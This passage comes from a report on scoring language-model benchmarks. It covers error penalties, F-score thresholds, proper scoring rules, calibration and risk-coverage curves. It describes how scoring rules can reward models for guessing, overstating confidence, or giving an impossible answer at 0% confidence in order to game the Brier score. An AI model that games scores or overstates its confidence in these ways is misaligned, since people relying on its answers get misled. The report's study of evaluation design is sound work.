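The two versions always rank models in the same order because the same conversion applies to every response, but their scores can differ widely. A model with 50 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 20 abstentions averages 0.65 with the reward and −0.4 with the penalty. In both versions it scores below a model that always abstains, which would average 0.75 with the reward and 0 with the penalty.

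### Chow's reject option

The threshold rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, in which a machine assigns each input to one of several classes. Chow's machine could also reject an input it was likely to misclassify. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that a person can then deal with the rejected cases.

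Chow's rule uses costs instead of points. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which a wrong classification has a cost of 1, a correct one has a cost of 0, and a rejection has a cost *r* between the two. If the machine has probability *p* of being right, classifying the input has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the machine should reject the input if *p* is no higher than 1 − *r*. A rejection cost of 0.25 gives a threshold of 75%, the same as an error penalty of 3. In general, an error penalty of *L* gives the same threshold as a rejection cost of *r* = 1/(1 + *L*).

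The paper *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and tests the idea on remote-sensing images.

The same problem affects language models. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each answer in a set, but only 60% of them are correct. With *L* = 2, the threshold is 67%, so the model answers and loses an average of 0.2 points per question.

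### Penalties in exams

The SAT, a US college-entrance exam, deducted points for wrong answers until 2016. The size of the deduction came from a different calculation, which sets the value of a blind guess at zero. On a question with *k* choices, a blind guess is right with probability 1/*k* and wrong with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*. Its expected score is

1/*k* − *L*(*k* − 1)/*k*

This equals zero when *L* = 1/(*k* − 1). The confidence threshold is then 1/*k*, the chance of guessing correctly at random.

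A true-or-false question has two choices, so it needs a penalty of 1 point. Questions on the old SAT had five choices, which calls for a penalty of a quarter of a point. The SAT used that penalty, according to the Math with Bad Drawings blog post *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014). A student who answered 100 questions at random would gain about 20 points from correct answers and lose about 20 on the other 80 questions.

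Many people called this a guessing penalty. According to the blog post, the College Board, which runs the SAT, never used the term, because the scoring can't distinguish a guess from a mistake in reasoning. The name also wrongly implied that students shouldn't guess. A student who could rule out just one of the five choices had a 25% chance of being right, above the 20% threshold, and gained an average of 0.06 points by guessing. With only two choices left, the average gain was 0.375 points.

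Cautious students could therefore score lower than bolder students with the same knowledge. A student who narrowed 20 questions to two choices each and then left them all blank would score 7.5 points less, on average, than one who guessed. So the score depended partly on a student's willingness to take a favourable gamble, although this arithmetic doesn't show how many students held back.

The College Board announced in 2014 that it would end the SAT's penalty for wrong answers. Education Week (2014) described the change as an attempt to remove some of the strategy from taking the test. Tutors can quickly teach students when guessing is worthwhile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014), officials also wanted the redesign as a whole to reduce any advantage from expensive private tutoring.

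Dropping the penalty simplified the strategy, since a student should now answer every question. *College Board Unveils 'Draft' Materials for New SAT* (Adams, 2014) reports that the new test also has four choices instead of five. A blind guess is now worth a quarter of a point on average, up from zero.

The case against the SAT's guessing penalty is weaker for language models. The College Board wanted to measure what students knew, but under the penalty, scores also depended on students' skill in deciding when to guess. People who use a language model depend on both its knowledge and its decisions about when to answer, so a test should measure both.

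The SAT's method of setting the penalty to cancel the average gain from a blind guess doesn't suit most factual tests of language models. For a question about someone's birthday, the penalty would be 1/364 of a point, which is far too small to discourage a model from giving an answer it thinks is 10% likely to be right. On open questions, the penalty has to reflect the harm that wrong answers do.

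### How a small penalty reverses a ranking

Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks first. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. The table shows both models' scores per 100 questions at different penalties.

| Error penalty, *L* | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
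| 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.08 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

The scores are equal when 20.6 − 76.8*L* = 16.0 − 20.8*L*, which gives *L* = 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. At any higher penalty, GPT-5-mini scores higher. Ranking o4-mini first therefore makes sense only if a wrong answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Two models swap ranks when the penalty for a wrong answer passes the difference in their accuracy divided by the difference in their error rates. This ratio is the number of extra correct answers the more accurate model gives for each extra wrong one. If the more accurate model also gives fewer wrong answers, it ranks higher at any penalty.

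Other pairs of models from earlier in the report swap places at very different penalties.

| More accurate model | Model with fewer errors | Extra correct answers per 100 | Extra wrong answers per 100 | Penalty at which they swap | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | 4.6 | 56.0 | 0.08 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 24.7 | 0.38 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 9 | 17 | 0.53 | 35% |
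| o3 | o1 | 12 | 17 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 | 4 | about 5 | about 83% |

In the first four pairs, a penalty of 1 puts the model with fewer errors ahead. In the last pair, Fable 5.1 stays ahead unless a wrong answer does about five times as much harm as a correct answer does good. (The calculation for that pair uses rounded figures and a small difference in error rate, so the true value could easily be 4 or 7.)

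### Guessing under SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA has its own way of combining correct and wrong answers into one number. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of two rates, accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. The harmonic mean of two numbers is a kind of average that stays close to the lower one. Wei and colleagues simplify the F-score to

*F* = 2*c*/(2*c* + 2*i* + *a*)

In this formula, *c*, *i* and *a* are numbers of questions instead of shares. Suppose a model switches from abstaining on a question to guessing, with a probability *p* of being right.

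1. The number of abstentions falls by 1, and either *c* or *i* rises by 1. The denominator, which we can call *D*, therefore rises by 1 whether the guess is right or wrong.
2. The numerator rises by 2 if the guess is right and stays the same if it is wrong, so on average it rises by 2*p*.
3. The expected F-score after the guess is (2*c* + 2*p*)/(*D* + 1).
4. This is higher than the old F-score, 2*c*/*D*, whenever *p* is above *c*/*D*.

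Because *F* = 2*c*/*D*, the threshold *c*/*D* is half the current F-score. A guess raises the F-score on average whenever

*p* > *F*/2

An F-score can't exceed 100%, so the threshold can't exceed 50%, and for most models it is far lower. The table shows the thresholds for some of the F-scores that Wei and colleagues published. Its last column gives the error penalty that would produce the same threshold.

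| Model | F-score | A further guess pays above | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.2% | 4.1% | 0.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.3% | 14.7% | 0.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 17.5% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 19.2% | 0.24 |
| o1-preview | 44.8% | 22.4% | 0.29 |

The weakest models have the lowest thresholds, so the F-score encourages guessing most in the models that are least likely to guess correctly.

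Wei and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem. They say that the F-score makes it worthwhile for a model to guess when it is at least 50% sure, and they correctly prove that such a guess always raises the expected score. The proof doesn't establish that 50% is the lowest confidence at which guessing raises the expected score, though a reader could easily take it that way. For example, o1-preview would have gained from any guess with more than a 22% chance of being correct.

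Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) had already proved the general result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. The F1 score is a common measure for programs that make yes-or-no classifications. The paper shows that the best threshold is half the highest F1 score the program can achieve. SimpleQA's F-score has the same form, and each wrong answer lowers both of the rates that the score combines.

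Lipton and colleagues also found that a classifier with no information to distinguish one case from another gets its best F1 score by labelling every case positive. Similarly, if a model gets 5% of SimpleQA answers right and has no information about which ones, it maximises its F-score by answering every question, even though 95% of its answers will be wrong.

A model can raise its F-score by guessing even when most of its guesses are wrong. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered the 35% of questions on which it abstained and got a fifth of them right, its error rate would have risen from 36% to 64%, yet its F-score would have gone up from 35.0% to 35.9%. Its net score would have dropped from −7 to −28.

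The F-score can also hide a large difference in error rates. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts gets about the same F-score by answering only 19% of all questions correctly. The first model answers 70% of all questions incorrectly, and the second about 5%.

Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai, later the first author of the *Nature* paper, with pointing out the weakness of the F-score. They suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead, and Jackson and colleagues adopted the idea for AA-Omniscience with a penalty of 1.

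### Who decides what a wrong answer costs?

A fixed penalty is open to criticism because someone has to choose its size. Wei and colleagues themselves call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". The penalty of 1 in AA-Omniscience is simple but not based on any measured harm. Kalai and colleagues object that the resulting 50% threshold won't suit every use, though they consider it arguably better than a threshold of zero.

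Scoring by accuracy also means choosing a penalty, in this case zero. That treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, which is a poor judgement for most uses. If a benchmark publishes both *c* and *i*, readers can calculate *c* − *L* × *i* for whatever penalty *L* they consider right.

Researchers have also tried to compare systems without choosing a penalty for wrong answers. One method is to plot the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more cases. Hendrickx and colleagues report that these accuracy-reject curves are widely used for classifiers, but that some systems don't let a tester set the rejection rate directly. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" to some questions gives a single point on the curve. To draw the rest, a tester needs a confidence score for each answer or has to repeat the test with different instructions.

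Another method limits how often a system may abstain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes this approach for classifiers. But a limit that works on one test can fail on another. If a model knows the answers to 90% of the questions, a 20% limit on abstentions lets it decline the other 10%. If it knows only 40%, it can decline another 20% but must guess on the remaining 40%. The limit still implies a penalty for errors, and that penalty changes with the difficulty of the questions.

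A harder problem is that some errors on a test can do more harm than others. For example, overstating the number of people an elevator can carry is dangerous, while understating it might only make some people wait for the next one. A tester could give each possible error its own penalty, but someone would then have to judge the harm of thousands of answers, and Kalai and colleagues describe assessing different harms as challenging. They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that the model doesn't have to work out how serious an error would be.

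### A model that never answers

A model that always abstains scores 0 at every penalty. That score would have placed fourth in the first AA-Omniscience results, and higher penalties improve an abstaining model's relative position. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at 3 and at 9 on a test of 4,326 questions and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

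This looks absurd, because the four models contain a great deal of knowledge and the program contains none. Hendrickx and colleagues rightly say that a system that almost never makes a prediction is inadequate for practical use. The F-score avoids the problem by giving the lowest possible score to a model that answers nothing, but it also encourages weak guesses.

The result makes more sense as advice to someone who would act on every answer without checking it. If each error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, that person would be better off using none of the four models on questions this hard. If that conclusion seems wrong for a particular use, the penalty is probably too high for it. The person may catch many of the errors, for example, or may suffer more from getting no answer than the score assumes.

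### When no answer is also costly

A score of 0 for abstaining is only the baseline for measuring gains and losses, and abstaining can still do harm. Suppose a traveller with a minute to spare asks which platform the last train leaves from, and there is nobody else to ask. Without an answer, the traveller will probably miss the train. A wrong answer has much the same result, so even a weak guess is worth having.

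To include the cost of abstaining, compare all three outcomes in the same unit, such as money or time. Hendrickx and colleagues use *C*<sub>c</sub> for the cost of a correct prediction, *C*<sub>r</sub> for the cost of a rejection and *C*<sub>e</sub> for the cost of an error. Answering has a lower expected cost than abstaining when *p* is above (*C*<sub>e</sub> − *C*<sub>r</sub>)/(*C*<sub>e</sub> − *C*<sub>c</sub>). The error penalty with the same threshold is

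*L* = (*C*<sub>e</sub> − *C*<sub>r</sub>)/(*C*<sub>r</sub> − *C*<sub>c</sub>)

The numerator is how much worse an error is than an abstention, and the denominator is how much better a correct answer is than an abstention. As abstaining gets worse, the numerator shrinks and the denominator grows, so the penalty falls. If an abstention is as bad as an error, as it is for the traveller, the penalty is zero and the model should always give its best guess.

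### Setting the penalty for a reference book

Suppose a publisher uses a language model to find dates for a reference book. An editor takes 1 minute to read each reply. If the model abstains, the editor spends another 10 minutes looking up the date. If the model gives a wrong date, the publisher prints it and later spends an hour dealing with the complaint and correcting the text.

| Outcome | Cost in minutes |
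|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 |
| Abstention | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Wrong answer | 1 + 60 = 61 |

The penalty is (61 − 11)/(11 − 1) = 5, so the publisher should want the model to answer only when it has at least a five in six (83%) chance of being right.

The penalty depends heavily on the work people do around the model. If a proofreader who already checks the book catches half of the wrong dates, and each one caught needs only the 10-minute search, the average time spent on a wrong answer falls to 36 minutes. The penalty drops to 2.5 and the threshold to 71%. If instead the proofreader catches nothing but each search takes half an hour, an abstention takes 31 minutes, the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

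The publisher can also use the original penalty of 5 to choose between two models. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right and 22% wrong, and Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. In the next table, partly correct answers count as abstentions, and the publisher's questions are assumed to be as hard as those in AA-Omniscience.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
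|---|---|---|
| Score at *L* = 5 | 68 − 110 = −42 | 59 − 25 = 34 |
| Minutes on correct answers | 68 | 59 |
| Minutes on abstentions | 110 | 396 |
| Minutes on wrong answers | 1,342 | 305 |
| Total minutes | 1,520 | 760 |

Looking up all 100 dates without a model would take the publisher 1,000 minutes. Using Carbon would take four hours less, while using Fable 5.1 would take almost nine hours more, even though it is more accurate than Carbon.

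A publisher's questions would probably be easier than those on AA-Omniscience, so the publisher should test both models on dates it has already checked. But it doesn't need a precise penalty. With these results, Carbon is the better choice at any penalty above about 0.5, and using it saves time compared with looking everything up as long as the penalty is below about 10.

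## How can a model's stated confidence be scored?

A tester who penalises wrong answers has to choose a confidence threshold before the model responds. If the model gives a probability with each answer, the people using it can choose their own threshold afterwards. The publisher in the last example could look up every date with a probability below 83%, while someone playing a pub quiz could use every answer. This works only if the probabilities are informative, so a tester needs a way to score them.

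### Two scores that make honesty pay

The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *y*)² over all questions, where *q* is the probability the model assigns to its answer being right, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. An answer given with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The logarithmic score is the average of −ln *q* for right answers and −ln(1 − *q*) for wrong ones, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. A lower score is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.

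Both are proper scoring rules. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses between listed options, defines such a rule as one whose expected value is best only for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. To check this for the Brier score, suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right but reports *q*. Its expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

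The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the squared term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the expected value is lowest there. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the expected value is again lowest at *q* = *p*.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and *y* instead of its square. A model that is 70% sure would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reported 70% and 0.30 if it reported 100%, so it would do better by exaggerating.

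The two proper rules differ most on confident mistakes.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the average penalty infinite.

Researchers seldom report the Brier score or the logarithmic score. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three conferences, appearing in more than half of the papers. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% and the logarithmic score in fewer than 5%.

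### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer every question and each gets 70% right. Model A always gives a confidence of 95%. Model B gives 90% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Model C always gives 70%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.055 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Calibration error | 25 points | 23 points | 0 |

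A's Brier score, for example, is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27. The last row gives the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. To compute it, the tester groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, squares the gaps, averages them over all answers and takes the square root.

C is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster, an analogy inspired by the statistician A. P. Dawid. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by saying "30%" every morning, but the forecast wouldn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

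The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to sort right from wrong. If a share *r* of the answers given with confidence *q* are right, their average score is

(*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The first term measures miscalibration and the second measures the uncertainty left within the group. C's 0.21 is all uncertainty. A has the same 0.21, plus 0.06 for overconfidence. B's 0.055 is all miscalibration, because every answer at 90% is right and every answer at 40% is wrong. B is therefore easy to correct, since someone who has seen enough of its results can read 90% as "right" and 40% as "wrong". No relabelling would make C's confidence useful for choosing between answers.

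Brier scores can mislead when the models being compared differ in accuracy. A model that gets 95% of questions right and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475. That is better than B's score, even though this model's stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam give a confidence estimate with each answer, and the exam's leaderboard shows RMS calibration error beside accuracy. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that the first models tested had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%, which it calls strong evidence of hallucination.

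Kalai and colleagues accept that calibration error may loosely indicate hallucination, but they argue that it doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence hallucinates every time, yet its calibration error is zero. If the model instead answered every question correctly with 0% confidence, it would never hallucinate but would have a calibration error of 100%. They add that withholding a doubtful answer is often better than attaching a low percentage to it, particularly when users ignore such warnings.

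Accuracy also affects the published calibration figures in less extreme cases. A model that gives 90% confidence on every answer has a calibration error of 80 points if its accuracy is 10%, and 45 points if its accuracy is 45%. The error falls by almost half, even though the model is no better at judging its own answers.

The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results from February 2026. The last column adds accuracy to calibration error. The sum is an upper limit on the model's average confidence, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the root-mean-square (RMS) gap.

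| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 points | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 points | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 points | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 points | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 points | 89% |

Opus 4.6's calibration error is 37 points lower than Llama 4 Maverick's, and its accuracy is 29 points higher. If both models' average confidence was near 100%, most of the difference in calibration error came from Opus 4.6 answering more questions correctly.

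Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they overstate what they know. On the leaderboard of August 2025, one model had an accuracy of 21.6% and a calibration error of 72 points, while another had an accuracy of 20.3% and a calibration error of 34 points. The second model's average confidence was therefore at most about 54%.

The way the exam was made also makes models look more overconfident than they are. Scale AI accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each and gets 20 wrong. If a tester keeps only those 20, the model has a calibration error of 80 points on them. The effect is weaker for models that weren't used to select the questions, but different models often fail the same questions.

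Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because they make a correct, confident answer look overconfident. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, investigated the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and suggested that around 30% of the text-only answers could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding.

### From a list of answers to a curve

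For many uses, the order of the confidence percentages matters more than their exact values. If wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, an operator can withhold the least confident answers and keep the rest. This is called selective prediction, and a tester can measure it in five steps.

1. Have the model answer every question and give a confidence for each answer.
2. Rank the answers from most to least confident.
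3. Keep only the top share of the list. That share is the coverage.
4. Calculate the share of the kept answers that are wrong, which researchers call the selective risk.
5. Repeat for every coverage up to 100% and plot the results.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces this risk-coverage curve to work from 2010. Coverage is *c* + *i*, and selective risk is the error rate among attempts.

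Suppose a model answers ten questions and the fifth, eighth and tenth most confident answers are wrong.

| Coverage | Wrong answers kept | Error rate among attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 70% | 1 | 14% | 10% |
| 80% | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

An operator who could tolerate no errors would keep four answers. To compare systems without choosing a coverage, researchers usually average the error rate among attempts over all coverages. This average is called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Here it is 0.128 over the ten possible cut-offs.

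### A confident mistake can dominate the area

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AURC gives far too much weight to errors among the most confident answers. If the most confident answer is wrong, the error rate among attempts starts at 100% and falls gradually as the tester adds answers. With 1,000 questions, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error halfway down the list.

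A model can therefore get a better AURC than another even if it is less accurate and worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. The example below uses ten answers from each of two models. The second row gives the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
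| Pairs in the right order | 67% | 62.5% |
| Positions of the wrong answers | 1, 9, 10 | 3, 5, 7, 10 |
| AURC | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The second model scores better on the AURC because of the first model's single mistake at the top. Traub and colleagues propose the AUGRC, the area under the *generalised* risk-coverage curve, shown in the last row. It averages wrong answers as a share of all questions, *i*, instead of as a share of the answers kept. Under the AUGRC, in a test of 1,000 questions, an error in first place counts only twice as much as one halfway down. The choice of denominator matters here, as it did for the hallucination rate.

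For a large test, with *s* for the share of pairs in the right order and *c* for accuracy when the model answers everything, the formula is

AUGRC = (1 − *s*) × *c*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)²/2

The AUGRC falls when either accuracy or sorting improves. Traub and colleagues reject several other repairs because they don't meet this requirement. One subtracts the best AURC possible at the model's accuracy, but it still gives too much weight to confident errors, as the AURC does. Another uses only *s*, which ignores how many answers are wrong.

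The team compared the two areas on six image collections, using 13 ways of measuring an image classifier's confidence. The two areas gave different top three methods on five of the six collections. On one set of small photographs, the AURC ranked one method above another that had higher accuracy and better sorting. This happened because of confident errors, mostly on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels.

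These were not language models, but the same problem with labels arises when scoring language models. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. When a question's reference answer is wrong, a good model may give the right answer with high confidence and be marked wrong. Those few questions could worsen its AURC more than many real mistakes.

Neither area replaces the curve for someone with a particular use in mind. To tell a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, Traub and colleagues recommend fixing a cut-off and using the ordinary error rate among attempts.

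Both areas also ignore calibration. Model B scores 0.045 on the AUGRC, while A and C tie at 0.15 because A's exaggeration doesn't change the order of its answers. Traub and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a measure of sorting shouldn't also depend on calibration. That is reasonable if an operator can set the cut-off by checking past results. But the Brier score is the better test for someone who sees "95%" beside an answer and acts on it, because that person needs the number itself to be right.

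### Averaging over every penalty

The Brier score is also directly connected to penalties for wrong answers. In the version that gives *t* points for an abstention, suppose the model answers whenever its confidence *q* is above *t*. Averaging its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 shows the connection.

1. For thresholds below *q*, the model answers and earns *y*. These make up a share *q* of all thresholds, so they contribute *qy*.
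2. For thresholds above *q*, the model abstains and earns *t*. Adding up *t* from *q* to 1 gives (1 − *q*²)/2.
3. The average is therefore *qy* + (1 − *q*²)/2. Because *y* is either 0 or 1, *y*² equals *y*, and the average can be rewritten as

(1 + *y*)/2 − (*q* − *y*)²/2

The second term is half the Brier penalty. Over a whole test, the average score is (1 + *c*)/2 minus half the Brier score, so if two models have the same accuracy, the one with the lower Brier score gets the higher average.

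| Threshold | A | B | C | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.925 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average over all thresholds | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.745 | 0.50 |

At 75%, B answers the questions it gets right and abstains on the rest. C abstains on everything, and A still answers everything.

Flores and colleagues trace this result to 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues, and its interpretation in terms of decisions to Schervish in 1989. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) also connects it with Murphy's earlier work on forecasts. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) applies the result to language models and notes that it holds apart from scaling and a term that depends only on whether the answer is correct. Flores and colleagues equate the average loss with the full Brier score, but under their definition of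 loss it is half that score, which doesn't affect rankings.

That correctness term matters because a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Suppose a model's best guess at a birthday has a 60% chance of being right. If it gives that date with 60% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.24. It could instead give an impossible date, such as "40 May", with 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier score of 0. With the correctness term included, the best guess scores higher, with an expected score of 0.68 compared with 0.5 for the impossible date.

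Kalai and colleagues describe two extreme models, one always wrong and the other always right, that both state 0% confidence. Both score 0.5, the same as a model that always abstains. A user who followed their stated confidence would never act on an answer from either.

#### Which penalties should count?

Averaging over all thresholds still involves a choice, which is to weight them equally. Half of the thresholds are below 50%, where the error penalty is less than 1, and a hospital might consider all of those thresholds irrelevant.

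The logarithmic score comes from the same kind of average with different weights. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weight at threshold *t* as proportional to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). The weight at 99% is about 25 times the weight at 50%, so the logarithmic score suits users for whom rare, confident mistakes are very harmful.

Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds. They were responding to a 2017 medical objection that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use. For example, a tester might count only thresholds between 50% and 90%, which correspond to penalties between 1 and 9. B would then average 0.91 and C 0.75. A would average 0.70, the same as a model that always abstains.

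Rewarding abstentions and deducting points for errors rank models identically at any single threshold, but they can rank them differently when scores are averaged across thresholds. When deductions are averaged, a right answer earns *q* and a wrong one earns *q* + ln(1 − *q*), which falls without limit as *q* approaches 1. A's average is then 0.05, compared with 0.34 for C and 0.60 for B.

### Where the confidence comes from

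A tester can estimate a model's confidence by reading its internal probabilities, asking it for a percentage, or asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Recent experiments have mostly tested one method at a time on different questions, so they show weaknesses in each method but not which is best.

#### Token probabilities

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This method doesn't require asking the model extra questions, but it can understate the model's confidence in a fact. If a model gives 50% to "Wout Weghorst" and 45% to "Weghorst", its confidence in the player is 95%, although neither wording gets more than 50%. Testers also need access to the probabilities,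 which companies don't provide for every model.

These probabilities should be informative before fine-tuning, because the standard pretraining objective is the logarithmic score on the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if rescaling a model's probabilities would improve this score, training has not yet reached its best point, so pretraining tends to produce a form of calibration. They also cite studies from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, that found related forms of calibration in pretrained models. But later training that teaches a model to withhold plausible falsehoods should change these probabilities.

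#### Stated percentages

Any chatbot can state its confidence as a percentage when asked, and Humanity's Last Exam collects its confidence figures this way. In early 2026, leading models still overstated their confidence on its very hard questions. SimpleQA found the same tendency in 2024, but answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, so the percentages still gave some indication of which answers to trust.

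Difficulty ratings are a related kind of self-assessment, and they can fall as a model's errors increase. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a short irrelevant passage. The passage left the correct answer unchanged but lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. On average, the models rated the problems with the passage as easier. A difficulty rating is not a probability, so this result doesn't show that the models would also have stated higher confidence percentages.

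#### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives the same answer to seven of ten repeated requests, a tester can treat its confidence in that answer as 70%. This method doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, but the tester has to run each question several times.

Kalai and colleagues added a minimal version of this, a consistency check, to four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise it replied "I don't know". The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The error rates are accuracy minus the published net scores.

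| Model | Accuracy without → with check | Error rate without → with check | Error rate among attempts without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 correct ones per hundred questions, so it would raise the score at any error penalty above about 0.23. This threshold is highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at about 0.53, so all four models would gain at a penalty of 1.

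However, answers that agree can still be wrong. About a third of the wrong answers passed the check in the first three models, and about two-thirds did in Opus 4.5. Opus already declined about a third of the questions without the check, so it may have made its remaining mistakes more consistently.

Akimitsu also asked each version of every problem five times and measured how consistent the answers were, on a scale where 1 means the same answer every time. When the irrelevant passage was added to problems that didn't ask for an explanation, consistency rose from 0.860 to 0.867, while accuracy fell from 55% to 44%. When the prompt did ask for an explanation, consistency fell by less than 0.01 and accuracy fell by 13 points. Consistency therefore gave almost no indication that the models were doing worse.

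This was a hard test for the method because Akimitsu set the models to vary their output as little as possible, while a tester measuring agreement would normally allow more variation. The averages also don't show whether, within each group of problems, the less consistent answers were more often wrong. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, but reasoning models switched between answers, which a repeated-answer check can detect.

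## Do models guess less when wrong answers cost them points?

Models guess less when they are told that wrong answers lose points, but they still guess more often than the penalty justifies. Training them with a penalty has a larger effect. In several experiments, it cut wrong answers by at least half, though it usually cut some correct ones too. The models trained in these experiments were small.

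### Stating the penalty in the question

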